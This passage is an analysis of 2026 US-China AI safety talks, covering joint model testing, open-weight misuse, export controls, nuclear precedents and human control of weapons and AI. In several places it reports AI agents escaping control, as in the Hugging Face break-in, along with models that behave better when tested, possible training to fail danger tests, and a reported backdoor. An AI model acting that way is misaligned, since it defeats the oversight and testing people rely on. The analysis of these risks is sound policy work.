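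Xiao also describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which people in companies and universities know most about frontier models but governments have the authority to make policy. MacCarthy and Schonander see a similar mismatch in the Geneva meeting, where American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The trade officials who took over the talks in 2026 have authority, but they would need testers present to judge what was safe to disclose.

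The United States and its partners already cooperate on model testing. The American and British safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's model o1 before its release in 2024. That November, a group of governments that did not include China launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to develop common testing practices. The network ran a trial exercise with testing software from Britain and Singapore. The American and Chinese governments have announced no similar cooperation between their testers. China also lacks a close equivalent of the American testing office. Its AI Safety and Development Association, set up in February 2025, is a network of existing universities and research institutes.

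Experience in nuclear security shows the limits of relying on unofficial contacts. In 2016 the two countries opened a centre outside Beijing to cooperate on keeping nuclear material safe. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear threats, says that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. In July 2026 NTI held an unofficial dialogue at the centre with two Chinese organisations. The experts have maintained a relationship, but they can't restart official cooperation themselves.

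### Whether talks would leak technology

Critics of technical exchanges fear that China would use them to copy American technology or to find out what American experts know. Even a question can reveal what a scientist is working on. Someone who asks how to test a model that behaves better when it detects that it is being tested has probably worked with one. American experts would also learn from Chinese questions, but a country that believes it is ahead has more to lose from these exchanges.

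Disputes in 2026 have made these fears worse. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, officials in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had copied the abilities of American models, and Bessent suggested sanctions against them. China's national vulnerability database then reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude, as Xiao recounts. If each government suspects that the other's models are stolen or sabotaged, its officials will find it hard to defend testing them jointly.

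The main reply is that testing methods are largely public already, so Chinese engineers don't need diplomatic talks to learn about them. Anyone can download Inspect, the British government's testing software, or Singapore's Project Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Several leading companies also publish their frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Useful technology already flows out of China too. Xiao notes that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the escaped OpenAI agent in the Hugging Face incident.

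This reply is convincing for published methods, but the most sensitive tests are secret. Governments don't publish full tests of whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, and companies have good reason to keep their best elicitation techniques private. If the talks cover only public material, they will leak little, but both sides will learn less about the worst dangers.

American and Chinese officials could still learn things from each other that are not available online. Each side could say which published tests it trusts, what kind of result would make it ask a company to delay a release, and how it interprets a score that experts dispute. Neither side would have to show how to get a dangerous answer out of a model.

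The fear of spying also has some basis in history, and Americans have done some of the intelligence gathering. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how Agnew became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew had left Los Alamos by then and travelled as a private citizen. American experts wanted to know what kind of ground lay under the site because it affects the shock waves they use to detect and measure tests. Agnew told his hosts he was interested in geology and took some rock samples home with their permission. The Chinese had been discreet too. At a dinner in Washington in January 1979, Agnew had chatted with a physicist without knowing the man had led the experimental work on China's bomb.

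Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, rejects the common American view that China owes its nuclear weapons mainly to theft from the United States. China tested its first fission bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, after Soviet help had ended and years before scientific exchanges with the United States resumed. He thinks later cooperation made China a more responsible nuclear power, with better regulation of reactors and protection of nuclear materials. His argument about theft is persuasive for the early bombs, but it doesn't answer the 1999 accusation of theft, which concerned more modern warheads. Hecker also spent much of his career in the laboratories whose contacts he is defending.

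The early visits also show how hosts can limit what guests learn. When a Chinese energy delegation came to Los Alamos in June 1979, the laboratory presented its solar and geothermal projects and kept the visitors away from classified work. A cautious first exchange on AI could follow the same approach. Testers from both countries could evaluate an open-weight model that each already has, on a subject such as false answers, and compare their scores. Neither side would have to give the other access to an unreleased model. If their results differed, they would learn where their methods differ.

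## Misuse of open-weight models by non-state groups

The American and Chinese governments both want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals, but a rule against publishing dangerous weights would burden Chinese companies far more than American ones. Leading Chinese laboratories publish the weights of most of their models, while the strongest American models are mostly closed. Since October 2026, however, the Chinese government and several Chinese companies have begun to set their own limits.

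### The same enemies and different business models

In May 2026, Bessent said the talks would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, according to AI Safety in China. In September he told CNBC he wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers, and named uncontrollable agents, non-state actors and "cyber non-state actors", according to the Arizona Daily Star's *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

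Experts close to the Chinese government have described the same danger. Their AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is a voluntary guide to AI risks and ways of reducing them. It warns that AI models' knowledge of weapons could be "exploited by extremists or terrorists to acquire relevant know-how" (quoted in China Daily). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, explain that two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration released the framework, with contributions from research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Its coverage of the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is new, and it responds to the worldwide spread of open-source models.

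Each country would also suffer from an attack on the other. S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, argue that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing could disrupt the world as the COVID pandemic did. The US government therefore has its own interest in seeing Chinese factories protected from hacking.

The two governments disagree about open-weight models because Chinese companies gain so much from publishing them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes how open weights encourage innovation within China and let Chinese companies distribute their models abroad without an export licence, despite US controls meant to slow the country down. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, so they would lose little if governments stopped the publication of the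 most capable weights, and some of their cheapest competitors would disappear.

### China's own limits

Xi Jinping both encouraged open models and warned about AI in a speech at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports. Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3 the day before.

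A week later, ministers from 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States and China, endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance". The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* quotes an analyst, Wei Sun, who thinks the phrase helps governments that want to test and use open models but are hesitant about them. The statement sets out a shared principle about open models in general and does not commit either government to specific measures against misuse.

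Reuters reported in mid-2026 that China's Ministry of Commerce had met developers to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* pointed out that officials already had the power to block open releases, so their failure to use it suggested that they were not yet worried enough about the security risk to act.

On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a company would need a licence to export a large model's weights if the model was trained with at least 10^26 calculations, had at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or ranked in the world's top ten on some measure of performance. The draft would also ban exports of AI tools that can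 attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Companies had to start registering such exports at once, before the rules were final.

Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). It is less clear whether uploading weights to a public website counts as exporting them. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

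The draft's main purpose is probably not to keep models from terrorists. ChinaTalk groups the draft's controls on frontier models with those that protect Chinese intellectual property. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks cyberattacks in Asia, thinks officials increasingly regard models with strong hacking skills as strategic assets. But whatever its purpose, a licence requirement could keep weights from criminals if the government refused the licence before anyone published them.

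Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking skills of their latest models, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship without weights. Alibaba may have had commercial reasons, since it had already kept an earlier top model closed in the spring, when no export ban was under consideration.

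DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese publisher of open weights, went further on 3 December with a written policy. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. The Russian edition of Inc. describes its three levels:

- A model that trails the best open models in a risk area can go out after ordinary checks.
- One that matches or beats the best open models but trails the best closed ones needs a further risk assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
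- For a model that matches or beats the best closed models, DeepSeek must establish a sufficient margin of safety or keep the weights private.

DeepSeek will test candidate models with its online service's filters switched off, because downloaded copies do not include those filters, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). A model that fails the tests could still be available through DeepSeek's website.

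The policy's weakness is that it measures danger by comparison with competitors. If DeepSeek always stayed a few months behind the best closed models, its models could become steadily more dangerous without ever reaching the third level, because that level would rise as the closed models improved.

### How good open models are at hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated the gap between open and closed models in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which included finding and exploiting software flaws. It also had them attack simulated company networks on their own. The main simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

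On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that leading open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro lagged further on the network, where it fell short of a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

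Open models were also cheaper. A full run through the network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. About 70 runs with V4-Pro would cost as much as one with a closed model, so a criminal might accept the weaker model.

These results apply only to cyber skills. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the models might do worse against a real bank. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to them. AISI declines to predict whether open models will catch up as quickly with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that showed a sharp jump in hacking skills in April 2026.

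Kimi K3 was an early test of that. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly examined it using The Last Ones and 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
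| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| Browser flaws that let the model run its own code, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. In the browser test, it never managed to run its own code on a target, which is the most serious result. But its one complete attack on the network shows that an open model can compromise the network of a small, poorly defended company if someone directs it and provides initial access. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempt. The assessment was preliminary, and the agencies' overall estimate of K3's cyber ability rests on the browser test alone.

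Criminals are already using open models. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This shows that hackers find the model useful, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it.

### Terrorism and biological weapons

There is less evidence on terrorism. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet. Its researchers asked AI models to help prepare terrorist activity, and almost one-third of the answers gave meaningful help despite the models' safeguards. The study assessed only the answers, so it doesn't show whether they would enable someone to carry out an attack.

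Concern about biological weapons comes largely from the companies that build closed models. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned that their models might soon help novices develop such weapons, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. If open models become as capable, no company will be able to watch for dangerous requests or ban the users who send them.

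Experiments have not yet settled how much a model's advice would help an attacker. In a study that RAND, a US think tank, published in January 2024, small teams planned a biological attack, some using a language model and the internet and others using the internet alone. Experts who scored the plans found no significant difference between the two groups. But the models were much weaker than today's, and the teams only wrote plans. Researchers can't safely test the whole path to a weapon, so they test parts of it, and a good result on one part may not carry over to the rest.

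There is no good estimate for biology like AISI's 4 to 7 months either, and AISI warns against applying its figure to other abilities. Any prediction by a negotiator of the month when terrorists would have an open model with today's best biological skills would be a guess.

### From April to November

Defenders can use the lag to estimate roughly when open models will gain a hacking skill. If a closed model first shows the skill in April, a lag of 4 to 7 months means open models would gain it between August and November. With the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months, they would have gained it between October and the following February, so defenders now have two or three months less to prepare.

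The case of Mythos fits this timetable so far but doesn't confirm it. Kimi K3 appeared in July, three months after Mythos, and was well behind it. By November, several Chinese companies were deliberately weakening their models' hacking skills or withholding weights, so the lag depended on company policy as well as engineering. Those policies could lengthen the lag, but it could shrink suddenly if one capable developer released the weights of a model it hadn't weakened.

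The most useful thing to do in those months is repair software. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the program's maintainers and wait about 90 days before publishing the details. If a closed model finds a flaw in mid-April, the 90 days end in mid-July. Users then have a few weeks to install the repair before the earliest date an open model might find the flaw by itself. A careful bank can install it in that time, but a hospital with old equipment may take years.

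Much of this software is the same in both countries. Linux, for example, runs servers in Shanghai and Chicago, and a fix to it protects both. So American companies could help Chinese hospitals by using their best closed models to check shared software, without giving anyone in China access to the models.

Sharing the flaws themselves would be much harder. The US government keeps some flaws secret for its own operations. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials fear that Chinese intelligence agencies then use the flaws. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, and told its maintainers at an American non-profit foundation. The Chinese ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company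 had not promptly told the ministry too.

The two governments could make a modest agreement that wouldn't require either to disclose software flaws to the other. Each would promise not to punish researchers who report flaws in shared software directly to its maintainers, and the two would agree on which programs to check first. Chinese companies already do something similar on their own. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

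Governments could use the time to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders and customers more carefully, but they cannot make the DNA of a dangerous virus safe the way a patch fixes a software flaw.

### What the two governments could promise

Repairs reduce the harm a published model can do. The two governments could also make promises about the release itself or the people who later misuse the model.

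| Promise | What it would require | Who would bear most of the cost | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers test for dangerous skills and publish the results before the weights | Developers that now publish few tests | Repeat the tests |
| Shared danger thresholds | Both governments treat the same test results as dangerous | Whoever is closest to the threshold | Repeat the tests, if both trust them |
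| Delayed release | Developers keep weights private for an agreed time | Mostly Chinese companies | See whether the weights are online |
| Action against misuse | Police and companies pursue offenders and share evidence | Both governments | Difficult; depends on what the police disclose |

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed safety commitments that included red teaming for severe threats. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found them very similar to the commitments that companies from several countries had made in Seoul earlier in 2024. A year after signing, DeepSeek released its v3.2 model without publishing any safety tests, as Transformer pointed out. It may have run some privately. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site, cites an October 2026 analysis that found published safety results for only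 3.6% of 857 models (about 31) from nine leading Chinese companies. Many of the others were probably minor versions, but outsiders have little way to check a promise to test unless the developer also promises to publish the results.

Kimi K3 is an example of how testing before release could work. Moonshot opened the model to users through its own servers on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The gap between the two dates gave two governments a chance to test the model while Moonshot could still have kept its weights private, and AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. An agreement could make such a gap standard and lengthen it from eleven days to a month or two. It would also have to settle what happens when the results are bad, since Moonshot had not promised to wait.

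The same tests can be run on models from different companies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, compares the developers' own models with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Flash on the same 88 sets of safety questions. Another 311 tasks tested models as agents, for example by giving them malicious requests or hiding instructions in the material they read. A joint US-Chinese test could start with a public set of tests like this one.

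Thresholds are a harder problem. China's draft and California's law both use a threshold of 10^26 calculations, as did a 2023 US executive order, but a model trained with much less computation can still be dangerous. According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese models used about a fifth of that amount, and no model from Z.ai had more than two trillion parameters. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the open-weight model most capable of hacking in June 2026, would therefore have fallen below the Chinese draft's limits on both computation and parameters. Only the draft's vaguer top-ten condition could have covered it.

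A threshold based on test results would track the danger more closely. For example, the governments could agree to examine more closely any model that completes the test The Last Ones in at least half its attempts. Developers might then train their models to do badly on that test, so the testers would have to keep changing it.

Delayed release would address the problem most directly and would be the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see whether the weights are online. It would also be the least balanced, because a Chinese company would lose months of downloads while a company that never publishes weights would lose nothing. Chinese negotiators would probably have little reason to agree unless the US government offered something in return, such as early fixes for software that Chinese hospitals and power companies use.

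A promise to act against misuse is the most balanced one, since both countries already prosecute hackers. The two governments held regular talks on cybercrime for a few years after 2015, but they have no extradition treaty, and each would hesitate to share evidence that could expose its own hackers. Cooperation would be easiest against ordinary criminals, such as gangs that use AI for fraud. Cai of Fudan University includes these gangs among the subjects she thinks the two countries should discuss.

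### The case for leaving open models alone

AISI lists several large benefits of open models. An organisation can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will withdraw it. Researchers can also study its weights for safety problems. Countries without frontier laboratories depend on these models. Homeland Security Newswire notes that Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped fund, turned out to be built on a DeepSeek model, and that Singapore's national model uses Alibaba's Qwen.

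Closed models aren't necessarily less likely to escape human control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's closed models, and Anthropic reported similar incidents that summer. A government worried about this risk would have more reason to examine the American laboratories that develop closed models than individuals who download open-weight ones.

The case for openness is strong for most models but much weaker for the few that could do severe damage. If developers held back one model with exceptional hacking capabilities, organisations could still use thousands of other open models. A rule requiring this would be hard to keep narrow, because officials could use the power to block models for reasons other than safety.

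Some people suspect that safety is already a cover for commercial aims. In the autumn, the Chinese government accused Anthropic of spreading alarm to push Chinese companies out of the race, according to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*. American officials have voiced similar doubts. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an exemption from competition law so that laboratories could coordinate on safety, the head of the Federal Trade Commission warned that the request could look like "moat digging". Trump made the opposite complaint in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead of China.

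One way to judge such suspicions is to look at what a company gives up. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview from most paying customers. DeepSeek could lose the advantage that made it famous because of its policy. Neither decision looks like a simple attempt to hurt competitors, although commercial motives may play a part. If DeepSeek withholds its best weights, for example, customers who want the model will have to pay to use it on DeepSeek's servers.

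Even people who accept that the risk is real may want to keep open-source policy out of the talks. One reason is Cai's warning that AI security could become a general excuse for restricting open models. China began to restrict some releases in late 2026 without any agreement with the United States, which suggests a second reason. A Chinese official may find it easier to defend a rule at home if it doesn't look like a concession to Washington.

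The governments could avoid part of the dispute by discussing what a model can do before they discuss how its developer distributes it. Testers could agree that a certain hacking skill is dangerous in any model, open or closed. This would let the talks begin, but officials would eventually have to discuss the release of weights, because only the developer of a closed model can respond to a dangerous skill after release.

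### What nuclear and chemical controls could guard

Rivals have worked together before to keep dangerous technology from others. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Soviet leaders shared his concern, above all about West Germany. The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles under shared control, which the Soviet government saw as a way to give West Germany access to them. After the United States let the plan lapse, the two governments presented identical draft treaties in August 1967. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament.

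Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty is only one reason. The interest in preventing their spread has outlasted the Cold War. The United States, China and Russia pledged in November 2026 to discuss preventing it, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026).

The treaty is an encouraging precedent because it shows that two hostile powers can cooperate against a danger from third parties. But the superpowers asked other countries to make the main sacrifice, whereas an agreement on open weights would require it of companies in one of the two negotiating countries.

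The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer comparison. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, and they agreed on common conditions for nuclear exports. The group's rules are not legally binding, but they worked fairly well because few countries could make the equipment. China joined in 2004.

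The leading open-weight models also have few suppliers. Transpacifica estimates that Chinese laboratories provide practically all of the up-to-date ones, so a small group of suppliers could in principle cover most of the supply. But while Canada stopped sending India nuclear fuel and equipment after India's 1974 nuclear test, a developer that publishes a dangerous model makes it permanently available to everyone, so one careless member could defeat the purpose of the whole group.

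The Australia Group's members began coordinating their export controls in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with supplies from Western companies. The group, which does not include China or Russia, now also covers biological agents and equipment. Its controls extend to technical knowledge but exempt information in the public domain. China's draft AI rules have a similar exemption for technology that companies have already published. These exemptions are sensible because a licence can't make a public file secret again, but they mean that officials have to act before publication.

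UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is the closest match to Bessent's stated aim. It followed the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The resolution requires every country to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to protect related materials. China voted for it after American drafters dropped a call to intercept suspicious cargoes. A committee reviews how countries carry out the resolution but can't punish those that do little.

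Both governments could copy parts of this resolution by making it a crime to help terrorists use AI for weapons and by requiring their laboratories to protect unreleased weights from theft. An unreleased weight file is like a store of plutonium in that its owner knows where it is and can control access to it.

The comparison with nuclear material fails once someone copies a model file. International inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and they use scales, seals and cameras to check that none is missing. An inventory would not reveal a copied file, because the original would still be there. The Khan network's nuclear weapon designs posed the same problem. In 2008 the Swiss government said it had destroyed designs found with members of the network, but outside experts could not be sure that no other copies existed. However, the designs were of limited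 use to anyone without plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

A hacker with an open model needs little more than a rented server, but a group planning a biological attack would also need pathogens, equipment and laboratory skill. Existing controls on pathogens and equipment could still stop such a group.

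## Human control of weapons and of advanced AI systems

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Bessent announced a broader understanding on military decisions. Xi has also repeatedly said that AI in general must stay under human control. These promises apply to different systems, and outsiders have no good way to check whether a government is keeping them.

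### The nuclear sentence of 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They issued no joint text, and each government published its own account. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account has the same sentence with "stressed" instead of "affirmed". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both accounts in full. Only the American account adds that the leaders want to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

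The principle was already American policy. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar promise. China had never made one before Lima, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a US public radio report. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) mentions months of reported Chinese resistance. Two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse a Seoul conference document calling for human control over nuclear weapons.

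Neither government has explained what changed. The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records a reporter asking Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether China's position had changed. Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at their previous summit and now they did. He saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might never agree on anything about either technology, and said "you need to start somewhere".

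The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, while the 2022 promise also covers the information that reaches the person deciding. The difference matters because that information can be wrong. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. If software had been doing Petrov's job, Soviet leaders would still have controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they might have made it while believing an attack was under way. A country could automate that job today without breaking the Lima promise.

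"Control" is also undefined. A leader might order in advance that missiles launch automatically if an attack destroys the capital. A person would have made that decision, perhaps years earlier and without knowing the circumstances. The two governments have not said whether this would count as human control.

It is harder to tell whether they have reaffirmed the sentence. Sullivan had no assurance that Trump would carry it forward. In December 2024 Congress set out in a defence law that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but that is an American rule, not a promise to China.

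Trump and Xi had an obvious chance to repeat the 2024 sentence on human control on 19 November 2026, when they and Putin issued a declaration on nuclear war in Shenzhen. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* and Open Magazine's *'A nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026) describe the declaration's pledges on nuclear risks, the spread of nuclear weapons, fuel supplies and reform of the United Nations, but neither mentions a pledge on human control. There is no sign that either government has withdrawn the 2024 sentence, and both have since made statements about human control that are broad enough to include nuclear weapons.

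### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Bessent described the military understanding to CNBC the day after the summit. The Straits Times quotes three versions from the same interview:

- People should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would include minor ones.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which leaves minor ones out.
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which could leave everything after the launch to software.

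The differences may be accidental, since Bessent was answering questions on television. But VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding, so no published text shows which version the presidents accepted, if they discussed the wording at all.

The Chinese account contains only Xi's general call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays Xinhua. After the Lima meeting in 2024, the Chinese government attributed the nuclear sentence to both presidents, but Xinhua's report from Shenzhen presents the call as Xi's proposal to Trump and records no reply.

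Trump and Xi may have discussed military decisions privately, or Bessent may have given a military meaning to a general remark. Either way, this was the second time that an American account of a summit included a line on military AI that the Chinese account lacked. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that Chinese leaders are reluctant to publish promises about military uses of AI beyond nuclear weapons.

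### What "major" and "involved" would have to mean

Udinmwen points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. The answers matter much more for some uses of AI than for others.

If a president orders missile strikes on another country's airfields, the order satisfies all three of Bessent's versions of the understanding, because the operation is clearly major and a person ordered it. This would be true even if everything the president knew about the target came from software. Both countries already leave such orders to people, so the understanding would change their conduct only if one of them wanted software to launch missiles by itself.

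Suppose a program analyses drone images and intercepted calls and proposes 500 targets, and a commander approves the list in an hour. The commander has approved every target, but with about seven seconds for each, could not have checked much. Something similar may already have happened. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that officers using a system called Lavender sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account.

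Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander's approval of the whole operation would be enough, or whether someone would have to confirm each strike. Almost any targeting software in use today would pass if one approval were enough, but requiring approval for each strike would remove much of the speed armies wanted from the software. It is also unclear what counts as "major", because 500 strikes might each be minor but together amount to a large attack.

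Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure in wartime could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A rule that requires only a person's approval would not prevent that reliance.

A supersonic missile flying just above the sea may come into a ship's view less than a minute before it hits. Crews can therefore set their defences to fire automatically at anything the system identifies as an incoming missile. A person decides to turn the system on but does not approve each shot. No navy would accept a rule requiring approval for each shot, because the delay could cause it to lose ships.

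Most interceptions are too small to count as major operations, but a mistaken one may count. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, largely automatic American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. If a similar battery shot down a Chinese aircraft near Taiwan, officials in Beijing would probably regard it as a major military action, whatever the crew had intended. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons exempted many such defences from the senior review it required for other autonomous weapons. A written US-Chinese rule would need a similar exception, and the two sides would have to agree on how far from a ship or base it applied.

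They may also mean different things by control. In a paper for UN talks in 2022, China accepted weapons with a high degree of autonomy as long as people could suspend them at any time, and described such weapons as "always under human control". Bessent's word "involved" suggests a person takes part in the decision to attack. A swarm of drones that chose its own targets but obeyed an order to return might pass the Chinese test, but an American official could reasonably object that no person had decided on each strike.

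### Control of AI outside the armed forces

Xi was probably talking about much more than weapons. The Chinese government used nearly the same phrase in its October 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, where it asked developers to keep AI under human control. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi linked the phrase to making AI "secure and controllable", as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). At the White House in September, he applied it to "the development of AI". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes the presidents' remarks that day as their first joint response to warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

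A government keeps people in charge of weapons mainly through the orders it gives its forces. A commander chooses whether to let software decide, and superiors can forbid it. A company that loses control of a civilian frontier model does so by accident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and a rule that people must stay in charge would not have stopped them. To prevent such accidents, a company needs secure test environments, monitoring that an agent can't evade, and a reliable way to shut the agent down.

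Xi's phrase would therefore cover the Hugging Face attack, but Bessent's understanding would not, because the attack involved no military decision. An air-defence battery on automatic is the reverse case, since it may work exactly as its crew intended without anyone approving the shots. Both problems could occur in one operation. A general might approve a cyberattack on an enemy's radar, but nobody would control it any longer if the AI agent carrying it out spread into hospital networks and ignored orders to stop.

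This ambiguity makes it easier for both presidents to say they agree. It could cause trouble later if Chinese officials complained about accidents at American laboratories and American officials replied that the understanding covered only weapons.

### The case for negotiating about loss of control

Shortly before the September 2026 session, the Center for American Progress (CAP), a liberal US think tank, called for the two governments to discuss loss of control directly. CAP argues that researchers most need time to develop ways of controlling advanced models, and that competition between companies and between countries is reducing that time. It wants the governments to explore jointly slowing development, which it calls pacing the frontier. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support such international efforts, though their open letter did not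 explain how pacing would work.

CAP thinks the talks would need common self-interest but not trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an AI system that caused widespread chaos could threaten its hold. CAP expects the party to worry more about an American laboratory rushing out a model than about Chinese companies, which the party believes it can manage. That would give Chinese officials a strong reason to ask what the US government was doing about American laboratories. This is a plausible guess about how Chinese leaders think, but CAP supports it mainly with the party's record of suppressing threats and Xi's general remarks.

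CAP proposed that the Americans begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and answer Chinese questions. It also listed five results to aim for, including a joint declaration on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| CAP's proposal | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | The governments had agreed to set up an incident channel |
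| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None published, though Chinese negotiators wanted to define serious loss of control |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general AI dialogue with a meeting due in November, but no published plan to discuss pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None, though Bessent expected an exchange on testing |
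| A joint presidential statement on loss of control | None, though Xi had spoken of human control and Trump of "joint guardrails" |

The governments had adopted only the parts of the plan that would not slow anyone down.

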